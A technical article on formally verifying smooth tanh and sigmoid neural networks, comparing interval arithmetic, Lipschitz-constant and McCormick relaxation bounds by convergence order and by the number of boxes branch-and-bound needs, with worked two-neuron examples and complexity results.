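# Convergence order of relaxations and the number of boxes needed to verify smooth neural networks

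## Checking a smooth network box by box, and what convergence order measures

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given region, whereas testing checks only finitely many inputs. Interest in verification comes mostly from safety-critical uses such as driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and from the finding that changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier give a wrong answer.

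A network is a chain of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed one-dimensional curve, its activation function. In a smooth network, that curve is twice differentiable. Common examples are the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from −1 to 1.

The input region is usually a box, meaning a product of intervals, one for each input. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, state the problem in its usual form as showing that h(x) > 0 for all x in the region, where the real-valued function h is the network followed by a function that expresses the property. For a classifier, h is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, and the region contains all inputs that differ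 from a given one by at most a fixed amount in each coordinate. Verifying the property therefore means finding a positive lower bound on h over the box.

### Why a tolerance appears

For networks built from ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, x), an exact answer is possible in principle. Each neuron is linear on either side of zero, so once the side is fixed for every neuron, the whole network is linear on the corresponding part of the input region, and linear programming can settle the question there. With n neurons there are at most 2ⁿ such parts, which is finite but may be far too many to check.

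Tanh is not linear on any interval, because its second derivative is zero only at the origin. Splitting a neuron's range gives two shorter curves, and splitting each of those gives four.

It is not known whether a cleverer exact method exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), by Isac, Zohar and colleagues, proved that exact verification for a family of activations including sigmoid and tanh is decidable if and only if the first-order theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable. Tarski posed the latter problem, which has been open since the 1950s, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still gives its status as unknown. Some special cases are easier. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and remarks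 that similar results hold for tanh.

The standard workaround is to accept a small error. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) define a version of the problem with a gap: the answer must be "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Cases in between are excluded by assumption. They prove this version NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other activations in use, even when no layer has more than six neurons. Exact ReLU verification is also NP-complete. Accepting a small error therefore makes a problem of unknown decidability decidable, but gives no reason to expect fast answers in the worst case.

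### The branch-and-bound loop

Most methods that work with a tolerance follow the same loop, known as branch and bound. In its plainest form it splits the input box:

1. Put the whole input box on a list.
2. Take a box off the list and compute a lower bound for h on it.
3. If the bound is above zero, h is positive on the whole box, so discard it.
4. Otherwise evaluate h at some point of the box. A value of zero or below is a counterexample, and the loop stops. If the value is positive, cut the box into smaller ones, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

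An empty list proves that the function is positive. A bound below zero at step 3 is inconclusive, because the function may still be positive and the bound loose. Shi and colleagues run the same loop but split the ranges of values that enter individual neurons.

As written, the loop may never end. If the smallest value of h is exactly zero, no valid lower bound on a box containing that point can be positive, and step 4 may keep missing the point itself. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), the paper behind the verifier Charon, fixes this by having the loop stop and report a point as soon as its value is δ or less, instead of zero or less. The modified loop always terminates if each cut shrinks the box's diameter by at least a fixed factor and the diameter of the computed output region is at most a constant times that of the input box. Under these conditions, the computed interval for h is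 narrower than δ after enough cuts. Then either the point tried has a value of at most δ, and the loop reports it, or the whole interval lies above zero, and the loop discards the box. However, a reported point may be only a near-violation, with a value of h between zero and δ.

The second assumption requires the computed output region to shrink at least in proportion to the box, which is enough for the loop to stop eventually. How soon it stops depends on how fast the error in the bound vanishes as the box shrinks.

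### Range excess, order and prefactor

*Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations* (Bompadre and Mitsos, 2011) gives the definitions, which come from global optimization, the search for the lowest value of a function with many local minima.

A relaxation of a function f on a box Y in its domain is a pair of simpler functions, a convex one that is never above f and a concave one that is never below it. The tightest such pair is the convex and concave envelopes of f. The minimum of the convex function and the maximum of the concave one over Y are the ends of the computed output interval, which contains the true range of f on Y. The range excess is how far the computed interval extends beyond the true range, measured at the end where it extends further. Some authors instead use the difference in length between the two intervals, which is at most twice as large, so the choice affects only constants.

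A bounding method has Hausdorff order β if there is a constant K such that, for every box Y inside the region,

range excess on Y ≤ K · w^β,

where w is the width of Y. The constant K is the prefactor. It may depend on the function and the region, but one value has to serve all the sub-boxes. The definition needs only the computed interval, so it also covers methods that produce two numbers and no relaxing functions at all.

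Pointwise order γ is stricter, because it requires the gap between f and each relaxing function to be at most K · w^γ at every point of Y. It implies Hausdorff order of at least γ. If the lower function has its minimum at z, the true minimum of f is at most f(z), so the error in the minimum is at most the gap at z, which the pointwise condition limits to K · w^γ.

The converse fails, as one of Bompadre and Mitsos's examples shows. Let f(z) = z⁴ on [−1, 1]. The lower function is f itself, and the upper function on each interval is a constant equal to the larger of f's two endpoint values. Since f is convex, it takes its maximum at an endpoint, so the range excess is zero on every interval. The largest pointwise gap is s⁴ on [−s, s], but on [1 − s, 1] the constant exceeds f by about 4s at the left end, so the pointwise order over the whole region is only one.

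No relaxation of a smooth nonlinear function can have pointwise order above two. Suppose f has second derivative at least M > 0 on an interval of width w. A concave function above f must lie on or above the chord joining the endpoints, and at the midpoint the chord is at least M·w²/8 above f. The gap therefore cannot shrink faster than w². Hausdorff order has no such limit, which matters because branch and bound uses only the interval. Bompadre and Mitsos's theory uses pointwise order because it is preserved when relaxations are added, multiplied or composed, and Hausdorff order alone may not be.

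Bompadre and Mitsos measure a box by its Euclidean diameter, the length of its diagonal. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, use the longest side, which is more convenient for counting boxes. From here on, w means the longest side. In d dimensions the diagonal is between 1 and √d times the longest side. Converting from the diagonal to the longest side therefore leaves the convergence order unchanged but can multiply the prefactor by up to d^(β/2), which is √d at order one and d at order two.

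### Reading an order from a plot

Where the excess behaves like K · w^β, taking logarithms gives

log(excess) = log K + β · log w.

On a log-log plot this is a straight line whose slope is the order and whose height at w = 1 gives the prefactor. Two measurements are enough to estimate the order. If halving w halves the excess, the order is one, and if it quarters the excess, the order is two.

Schöbel and Scholz (2009), in *The theoretical and empirical rate of convergence for geometric branch-and-bound methods*, did this for a facility-location problem in the plane with 100 demand points, some with negative weights. They drew 200 random boxes of different sizes, computed three kinds of lower bound on each, and fitted lines to the logarithms of error and box size. Their error measure differs slightly because it compares the bound with the function's value at a chosen point of the box instead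 of the true minimum, and they measure box size by the diagonal. The fitted slopes were 1.00, 2.01 and 3.05 for methods with theoretical orders of one, two and three.

The fitted prefactors were 56.26, 0.90 and 6.36. The third-order bound's prefactor is about seven times the second-order bound's, so the third-order bound is tighter only on small boxes. Schöbel and Scholz put the crossover at a diameter of about 0.10, although their rounded constants give something nearer 0.15. A higher order guarantees a tighter bound only when boxes are small enough, and a verifier may run out of time before its boxes reach that size.

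A fitted slope is also weaker evidence than a proof, because the definition requires one constant that holds for all sub-boxes, and a plot covers only the boxes someone chose. For the z⁴ example, a plot of the pointwise gap on intervals centred at the origin would show a slope of exactly four.

### Counting boxes on a uniform grid

Suppose the user accepts an error of at most ε in the bound on each box. With order β and prefactor K, it is enough that K · w^β ≤ ε, which means

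w = (ε/K)^(1/β).

If the region is a cube of side D in d dimensions, a grid of boxes this wide has about D/w boxes along each side, and in total

N ≈ (D/w)^d = D^d · (K/ε)^(d/β).

The order divides the exponent. Going from order one to order two takes the square root of the factor (K/ε)^d. The prefactor and the tolerance appear only as a ratio, so doubling K costs exactly as much as halving ε. For D = 2, K = 1 and ε = 0.01 the counts are:

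| Inputs d | Order 1 (w = 0.01) | Order 2 (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |

Schöbel and Scholz derive the same kind of count for a loop that halves every side at each split, including the larger boxes processed before the smallest ones. With a starting diameter of 1, ε = 0.01 and a prefactor of 10, their worst case in two dimensions is 1,398,101 boxes at order one and 1,365 at order two. In three dimensions, it is 1,227,133,513 at order one and 37,449 at order two.

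These counts are upper limits. Wechsung and colleagues call Schöbel and Scholz's count very conservative, with some justification. A grid uses the finest boxes everywhere, while branch and bound discards large boxes wherever h is well above zero and needs small ones only near the inputs where the property comes closest to failing. The grid count is still the right starting point because it requires only β, K, ε, D and d.

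### A two-neuron example

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the different bounds comparable. Take one input x in [−1, 1], two tanh neurons, and the output

g(x) = tanh(1 + x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2).

The network g has a single hidden layer, and its maximum can be found with ordinary calculus. Its derivative is the slope of tanh at 1 + x minus the slope of tanh at 1 + x/2, which is zero at x = 0 because the two arguments are equal. For positive x, the first argument is larger and tanh is flatter there, so g decreases. For negative x in the interval, the order reverses and g increases. The maximum over the interval is therefore g(0) = −tanh(1) ≈ −0.762, and the second derivative there is g″(0) ≈ −0.320.

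On any box [−w/2, w/2], the maximum of g is g(0). The minimum is g(−w/2), because g drops a little faster to the left than to the right. For small w, the length of the true range is about 0.320 · (w/2)²/2 = 0.040 w².

| w | True range of g on [−w/2, w/2] | Length | Length / w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−0.9242, −0.7616] | 0.1626 | 0.041 |
| 1 | [−0.8082, −0.7616] | 0.0466 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | [−0.7727, −0.7616] | 0.0111 | 0.044 |
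| 0.2 | [−0.7633, −0.7616] | 0.0017 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | [−0.7620, −0.7616] | 0.0004 | 0.041 |

This function was chosen because its slope is zero at x = 0. The property to check is g(x) ≤ c, with c slightly above −0.762 (h = c − g in the earlier notation), and it comes closest to failing at x = 0. The slope is zero at any such input in the interior of the region, so the true range around it shrinks like w². The error of a first-order bound shrinks only like w, so on a small box nearly all of the computed interval can be error.

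The example also shows that the two kinds of order can differ. Near zero g is concave, so its convex envelope on a small box is the chord between the endpoints. The chord has the same minimum as g, so the range excess at the lower end is zero. At x = 0, however, the chord lies about 0.040 w² below g, and no convex function that stays below g on the box can be closer to it there.

For higher dimensions, add up d copies, one for each input:

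G(x₁, …, x_d) = g(x₁) + … + g(x_d) on [−1, 1]^d.

This is a network with 2d tanh neurons. Its maximum is d · g(0), at the origin. The inputs vary independently, so the true range on a cube of side w around the origin is d times the range in the table.

If a method bounds each copy with excess K · w^β and adds the results, the excess for G can reach d · K · w^β. Dimension then enters the grid count both as the exponent and inside the prefactor. With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and six inputs, a second-order method needs boxes of width 0.041 instead of 0.1, and the count rises from 6.4 × 10⁷ to about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. At order one it rises from 6.4 × 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁸. If boxes were measured by their diagonal, the prefactor at order two would be K again, because d · w² is the diagonal squared, but the number of boxes would be the same.

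## Interval arithmetic and Lipschitz constants: bounds of first order

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any method for bounding a network on a box. It computes an interval for each neuron instead of a single number. The half-width of a neuron's weighted sum is the sum of the half-widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Tanh is increasing, so it maps an interval [l, u] exactly onto [tanh l, tanh u]. Repeating these two steps layer by layer takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

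### Intervals through the two-neuron network

Take g(x) = tanh(1 + x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2) on the box [−w/2, w/2]. The first neuron receives [1 − w/2, 1 + w/2] and the second [1 − w/4, 1 + w/4]. The computed output interval is

[tanh(1 − w/2) − 2 tanh(1 + w/4), tanh(1 + w/2) − 2 tanh(1 − w/4)].

Both tanh ranges are exact, but their sum is not, because its upper end combines x = w/2 in the first neuron with x = −w/2 in the second.

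| w | Computed interval | True range | Range excess | Excess / w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−1.8103, 0.0398] | [−0.9242, −0.7616] | 0.8861 | 0.443 |
| 1 | [−1.2345, −0.3651] | [−0.8082, −0.7616] | 0.4263 | 0.426 |
| 0.5 | [−0.9835, −0.5595] | [−0.7727, −0.7616] | 0.2108 | 0.422 |
| 0.2 | [−0.8473, −0.6791] | [−0.7633, −0.7616] | 0.0840 | 0.420 |
| 0.1 | [−0.8040, −0.7200] | [−0.7620, −0.7616] | 0.0420 | 0.420 |

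The last column settles at 0.42, so the order is one. The value 0.42 is the slope of tanh at 1. Near x = 0 the first neuron contributes 0.42x to the output and the second contributes −0.42x, so the two cancel in g. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation and adds the sizes of the two changes, each 0.42 · w/2, which widens the interval by 0.42w at each end. At w = 0.1 the computed interval is about 200 times as long as the true range.

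The constant 0.42 applies at x = 0. On a small box around another point x, the excess is about w times the smaller of the slopes tanh′(1 + x) and tanh′(1 + x/2), which falls from 0.79 at x = −1 to 0.07 at x = 1. The prefactor 0.79 is valid for every sub-box. On a box [a, b], the computed lower end lies below g(a), and the upper end above g(b), by exactly 2(tanh(1 + b/2) − tanh(1 + a/2)). This difference is at most 0.79w because the slope of tanh(1 + x/2) is at most 0.79/2 in the region.

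For a tolerance of ε = 0.001, the constant 0.42 gives boxes of width 0.0024, or about 840 across [−1, 1]. A uniform grid sized for the worst constant needs about 1,570. Adapting the box widths to the local constant takes about 800, so 840 is a reasonable estimate. Bounds that stay linear in x keep the cancellation and need about 13 boxes.

With five inputs, the network G, the sum of five copies of g, has five times the excess, 2.1w. The boxes must be one fifth as wide, so there are 4,200 along each side and 4,200⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ in all. A machine that bounds a billion boxes a second would need about 41 years.

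Deeper tanh networks also have order at least one. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so an activation cannot lengthen an interval. The length of the output interval is therefore at most w times the sum of the entries in the output's row of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For g this sum is 1 · 1 + 2 · ½ = 2. The sum is a valid prefactor for any network, and it also meets the condition that guarantees Charon's loop terminates. However, if the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 3, the prefactor for ten layers can reach 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and the box count includes this factor to the power d.

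### The centre value and a Lipschitz constant

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. For a differentiable function on a box, the smallest such constant under Euclidean distance is the largest length of the gradient. This gives a second bounding method. Evaluate h at the centre c of the box. No point of the box is farther from c than half the diagonal, so

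h(x) ≥ h(c) − L · (diagonal / 2) for every x in the box.

The true minimum is at most h(c), so the lower bound is below it by at most L times half the diagonal. The prefactor on the box width is L/2 in one dimension and L√d/2 in d dimensions.

Each box takes one evaluation of the network. Beyond that, the bound depends on the weights only through L, which a verifier can compute once in advance. The usual choice of L is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. This product is valid because tanh has slope at most 1. For g, the first layer's weights (1, ½) have norm √1.25 and the second layer's weights (1, −2) have norm √5, so the product is 2.5. The steepest slope of g on [−1, 1] is about 0.25, near x = −0.8, so the product is about ten times too large.

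The product of the layers' norms is too large a bound on the Lipschitz constant L because it treats each layer's output as pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which treats the layers jointly. It assumes only that each activation is slope-restricted, meaning that the slope between any two points on its curve lies in a known interval [α, β], which is [0, 1] for tanh. This gives a quadratic inequality for each neuron. A semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function while requiring a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, then weights these inequalities to find the smallest L that they imply.

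For g the program can be solved by hand, and its answer is exactly 1. The derivative of g is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two tanh curves at their current inputs. If each slope can independently take any value in [0, 1], the difference can reach 1. Limiting the slopes to those that occur for x in [−1, 1] puts s₁ in [0.07, 1] and s₂ in [0.18, 0.79], which lowers L to 0.82. To reach 0.25, a method would have to use the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

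| Source of L for g | L | Boxes for one input | Boxes for five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2.5 | 2,500 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| LipSDP, slopes in [0, 1] | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Slopes limited to their range on [−1, 1] | 0.82 | 820 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Steepest true slope | 0.25 | 250 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |

All counts are for ε = 0.001. In the last column, the error per box is 5 · L · w/2. One factor of √5 comes from the longer gradient of G and the other from the diagonal of the cube. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 10 in L, so their box counts differ by a factor of 10 with one input and 100,000 with five. With d inputs, a tenfold error in the constant multiplies the count by 10^d for a first-order method and by 10^(d/2) for a second-order method.

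A more accurate estimate of L is therefore worth computing when d is more than two or three, but it takes a lot of computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but notes that LipSDP-type methods still scale much worse than the norm product. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how to speed them up without losing accuracy, by splitting the program's one large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. The speedup increases with depth.

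This assumes that L stays fixed as the boxes shrink. Now suppose the verifier recomputes the slope ranges on every box. On [−w/2, w/2], the slope of the first tanh stays within about 0.32w of 0.42 and the slope of the second within 0.16w of it, so the slopes differ by at most 0.48w. The bound's error is then at most 0.48w · w/2 = 0.24w², which is second order. If that constant held on every box, about 31 boxes would be enough for one input. However, each box would need a new Lipschitz bound instead of a single network evaluation.

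### Verifiers built on Lipschitz constants

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) introduced DeepGO, the first prominent tool of this type. For a network with one input, each evaluated point gives a lower bound that falls away on both sides with slope K, the assumed Lipschitz constant. Taking the highest of these bounds at each x gives a sawtooth below the function. DeepGO evaluates the function where the sawtooth is lowest, which replaces that low point with two higher ones, and stops when the lowest point is within ε of the smallest value found. For several inputs it nests the search, so each evaluation in the first coordinate requires a complete search over the remaining ones. The errors add across levels, and the numbers of evaluations multiply.

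Since the method needs only function values and a constant, it handles sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers, which the constraint-solving tools of the time could not. Ruan and colleagues tested it on six networks with two inputs at ε = 0.01. The runs took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on a laptop, and the single-layer network with 1,000 neurons took 1.8 seconds. In a second experiment, they tested networks of up to 19 layers on 14 × 14 images of handwritten digits, letting eight pixels vary and setting ε = 0.05. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says the number of perturbed input dimensions limits the tool, as the exponent d would lead one to expect.

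In the DeepGO paper, Ruan and colleagues give ½‖W‖ as the Lipschitz constant of a sigmoid layer with weight matrix W. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so this constant is twice as large as necessary. Three such layers make the network's constant 8 times too large, which with five inputs multiplies the number of boxes by 8⁵ = 32,768.

The second weakness affects soundness. To speed up the search, DeepGO replaces K with the steepest slope between neighbouring points evaluated so far, multiplied by a safety factor η > 1. This estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many points, but it is not guaranteed to do so when the search stops. In the running example, a search for the maximum of g that starts from the two ends of [−1, 1] finds the values −0.924 and −0.846, which give a slope of 0.039. With η = 1.1 the sawtooth peaks at −0.842, only 0.004 above the best value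 found, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the search stops, although the true maximum is −0.762. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) keeps both the nested search and the sampled constant, so the same objection applies.

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) avoids the problem by taking L from LipSDP, which computes a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It uses the centre-value bound above, splits each box along its longest side, and passes up to 512 boxes at a time to the next round. The method was tested on a double integrator, a standard control problem with a two-dimensional state, steered by a small network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Bounding the reachable states over five time steps required solving 20 minimisation problems, and the branch counts below are totals over these problems.

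| Tolerance ε | Branches | Time (s) | Branches, network trained for a lower L | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 0.99 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 1.20 | 1,500 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 8,800 | 1.52 | 2,900 | 1.23 |

On a uniform grid, a first-order method with two inputs needs 100 times as many boxes for each tenfold reduction in ε. Here the two reductions multiplied the number of branches by only 3.9 and 2.0, evidently because the loop had discarded most of the region while its boxes were still large. Training for a lower Lipschitz constant reduced the number of branches by a factor of three to five but saved little time, presumably because fixed steps such as solving the semidefinite programs take most of the time at this size. A method that combined linear bounds with input splitting took 0.89 seconds on the same task.

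Entesari and colleagues also ran a quadrotor model with six state variables over 12 time steps, but they did not report branch counts. The model's starting box is only 0.0002 wide in three of the six dimensions, so at the start the problem is closer to three-dimensional. They recommend the method for low-dimensional inputs and networks with small Lipschitz constants.

Another line of work applies branch and bound to the Lipschitz constant itself. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) splits the input region of a ReLU network and bounds the constant on each part until the bound is exact or as accurate as the user wants. *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends this to other piecewise linear networks and, when the region is the whole input space, to the global constant. Both require a network with finitely many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient. A tanh network has no linear pieces, so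 these tools do not give an exact L for smooth networks, and LipSDP and its faster variants remain the main source of good constants.

### What function values alone can achieve

A better algorithm might seem able to escape the factor (1/ε)^d. For methods that see only function values, a short proof rules this out. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, considers functions on the unit cube in d dimensions that change by at most L times the largest coordinate difference, and asks how many evaluations any method needs to find a value within ε of the minimum. The answer is at least about

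(L / 2ε)^d.

The proof uses an adversary argument. Suppose the cube is divided into p^d smaller cubes of side 1/p and every query returns 0. If the method stops after fewer than p^d queries, at least one small cube contains no query. The answers are then consistent with both the zero function and a function that is 0 outside that small cube and slopes down to −L/(2p) at its centre. Whatever the method returns is wrong by L/(2p) for one of these two functions, so an error below L/(2p) requires at least p^d queries. Setting L/(2p) = ε gives the bound.

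The Lipschitz verifier's box count matches this exactly. In the largest-coordinate distance, the centre-value bound has prefactor L/2, and a grid on the unit cube needs (L/2ε)^d boxes. The uniform grid is therefore optimal in the worst case, as Nesterov notes. Choosing points adaptively or at random does not help. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) uses a probabilistic version of the hidden-dip argument to cover methods that pick points at random. In *LIPO+*, Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove that a family of algorithms that uses the Lipschitz constant to skip points that cannot improve on the best value found approaches pure random search as the dimension grows.

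Smoothness lowers the exponent. If the gradient is also Lipschitz, with constant L, a dip must be wider to level off at its rim and its bottom. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, constructs a smooth dip of depth ε and radius 2√(ε/L), whereas the earlier cone-shaped dip had radius ε/L. Fewer of the wider dips fit into the region, and the number of evaluations grows like (L/ε)^(d/2). Gradient evaluations do not improve this rate, since the adversary also returns a zero gradient. For functions whose r-th derivatives are bounded by L, Benning gives the exponent d/r and credits the result to a 1992 paper by Wasilkowski.

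These exponents match the d/β in the grid count, with β = 1 for Lipschitz functions and β = 2 for Lipschitz gradients. A second-order method reaches the best possible exponent when only a bound on the second derivative is known. *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020) gives an algorithm with quadratic error that is optimal for methods using values and gradients. Tanh has derivatives of every order, so the theory allows exponents below d/2. But the bounds on those derivatives grow with the order. At 0, the third, fifth and seventh derivatives of tanh are −2, 16 and −272.

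Lower bounds of this type assume that the method knows the class to which the function belongs and learns everything else from an oracle that reports the function's local behaviour at one point per call (Nemirovski, 1994, *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*). A verifier also has the network's weights. For example, a ReLU network with 2d + 1 neurons can compute a hidden pyramid-shaped dip around a point c. It uses 2d neurons to form the sum of the distances |xᵢ − cᵢ| and one more to cut it off. Finding the dip by queries takes exponentially many evaluations, but a verifier can find c directly by reading the weights.

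The weights of the network G show that it is a sum of five functions of one input each. A verifier can bound each function separately to a tolerance of 0.0002. This takes 4,200 interval boxes per function and 21,000 in total, instead of 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The Lipschitz verifiers above do not use such structure. After obtaining L from the weights, they only evaluate the network, so the lower bound applies to them.

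### Hardness with the weights in view

Reading the weights does not remove the exponential dependence on d in general. The known results concern ReLU networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. The proof lets the input dimension grow with the problem and leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify.

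Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) settled that question in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For a ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers of weights and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the exact method of solving one linear program per linear region takes at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) programs. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most about 79 million regions. The paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general, because for a fixed number of layers the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time.

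The proof encodes the problem of finding k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another in a graph whose nodes have k colours. Froese and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer and k inputs, one per colour. They label the nodes with numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so that the sum of two labels identifies an edge. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2, one unit for each node and edge, if such nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they do not. Under the hypothesis, the graph problem needs time that grows like the number of nodes to a power proportional to k, so finding the network's maximum does too, with d = k.

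Because the gap between the two cases is 1, any method that computes the maximum to within less than ½ solves the graph problem, so the result is relevant to verification with a tolerance. The gap also extends the result to at least one smooth activation, the softplus function ln(1 + e^(tz))/t. This function differs from max(0, z) by at most ln(2)/t, so replacing each ReLU by a softplus with large enough t changes the network's maximum by less than ¼, and the two cases remain distinguishable. Tanh and sigmoid would need a further step, because no single neuron of either type approximates a ReLU over a long range.

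Verification is easy for some activations. For example, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that with the identity as activation, the network is a linear map and the usual questions about its inputs become linear programs. The hardness result also concerns the worst network of a given size, and G, whose five inputs never interact, is far from the worst.

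## McCormick relaxations: the rules of Bompadre and Mitsos

A McCormick relaxation bounds each neuron's value below by a convex function of x and above by a concave one, and also gives an interval containing the value. Because the two functions depend on x, changes in a neuron's inputs largely cancel when the next layer adds them, whereas interval arithmetic does not cancel them.

Garth McCormick published the construction in 1976 for factorable functions, which are functions built from simple one-variable functions by finitely many additions, multiplications and compositions. Tanh networks are factorable. Bompadre and Mitsos later worked out how each operation affects the convergence order.

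### The three rules

The lower function for a sum is the sum of the two convex functions, and the upper function is the sum of the two concave functions. A negative weight swaps the lower and upper functions, so the lower function for −2a is −2 times the upper function for a.

For a product, suppose g₁ takes values in [a₁, b₁] and g₂ in [a₂, b₂]. Neither g₁ − a₁ nor g₂ − a₂ can be negative, so their product cannot be either, and multiplying it out gives

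g₁ · g₂ ≥ a₂ · g₁ + a₁ · g₂ − a₁ · a₂.

The right-hand side is linear in g₁ and g₂. Replacing each with its lower or upper relaxation, depending on the sign of its multiplier, gives a convex function of x. Using the upper endpoints b₁ and b₂ gives a second convex function in the same way, and the pointwise maximum of the two is the lower relaxation. The upper relaxation comes from pairing the lower endpoint of one factor with the upper endpoint of the other. LSTMs and transformers need this rule because they multiply neurons' values together, while a plain tanh network multiplies them only by constants.

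The composition F(f(x)) takes more care. Write fᵘ and fᵒ for the functions below and above f, and let T be an interval that contains all their values on the box. Let Fᵘ be a convex function below F on T, with its lowest point at m. McCormick's lower function for the composition is

Fᵘ(mid{fᵘ(x), fᵒ(x), m}),

where mid picks the middle one of three numbers. The value f(x) lies somewhere between fᵘ(x) and fᵒ(x), and on that stretch Fᵘ is smallest at the point nearest to m, which is the point that mid returns. If F is the square function, for example, m is 0 whenever T contains 0. The bound is then 0 if 0 lies between fᵘ(x) and fᵒ(x), and otherwise the square of whichever of them is nearer to 0. The upper function works the same way, with a concave Fᵒ above F and the point where Fᵒ is highest.

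The rule is simpler for tanh. Its envelopes are increasing, so m is the left end of T and mid always returns fᵘ(x). The neuron's lower function is Fᵘ(fᵘ(x)) and its upper function is Fᵒ(fᵒ(x)).

### The two-neuron network with McCormick's bounds

In g(x) = tanh(1 + x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2) on [−1, 1], both neurons receive values between 0 and 2, where tanh is concave. The tightest concave function above tanh is therefore tanh itself, and the tightest convex function below it is the secant through the two ends of the curve. If s₁ and s₂ are the secants of tanh(1 + x) and tanh(1 + x/2) on the box, the sum rule gives

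lower function: s₁(x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2)

upper function: tanh(1 + x) − 2 s₂(x).

Setting a derivative to zero finds the minimum of the first and the maximum of the second.

| w | Computed interval on [−w/2, w/2] | Range excess | Excess / w² | Excess, interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−1.0470, −0.6053] | 0.1563 | 0.039 | 0.8861 |
| 1 | [−0.8404, −0.7218] | 0.0398 | 0.040 | 0.4263 |
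| 0.5 | [−0.7815, −0.7516] | 0.0100 | 0.040 | 0.2108 |
| 0.2 | [−0.7648, −0.7600] | 0.0016 | 0.040 | 0.0840 |
| 0.1 | [−0.7624, −0.7612] | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.0420 |

The McCormick bound converges with order two, and its constant at x = 0 is 0.040. It is about six times tighter than interval arithmetic on the full region and about a hundred times tighter at w = 0.1. For a tolerance of 0.001, boxes can be 0.158 wide, so 13 of them cover the region, where interval arithmetic needed 840. The constant for the network G with five inputs is five times larger, so its boxes can be 0.071 wide and the grid needs about 1.8 × 10⁷ of them, compared with 1.3 × 10¹⁸ for interval arithmetic. Each McCormick bound takes more computation, but at a million boxes a second the whole grid takes 18 seconds.

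A prefactor that holds for every sub-box is somewhat larger. If a curve's second derivative is at most M in absolute value, its secant over an interval of width w is within M · w²/8 of the curve. For tanh, M is 0.77, so the bound is 0.096w². The lower function differs from g only by the gap between tanh(1 + x) and its secant, so this bound applies to it. The gap on the upper side is at most half as large. A grid sized with the prefactor 0.096 needs 20 boxes.

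Away from x = 0 the bound is often exact. For example, on [−0.6, −0.5] both relaxing functions increase with x and equal g at the ends of the box, so the range excess is zero, compared with 0.062 for interval arithmetic.

### Exact ranges that add up to a first-order bound

In the previous section, the interval for each tanh neuron in g was exact, but the sum was still only first order. Bompadre and Mitsos reduce this to its simplest case, z + (−z). On [−ε, ε], the constants −ε and ε bound the range of each term exactly, so both bounds have arbitrarily high Hausdorff order. Adding them gives the interval [−2ε, 2ε], but the true sum is always 0. The excess is 2ε, the width of the box.

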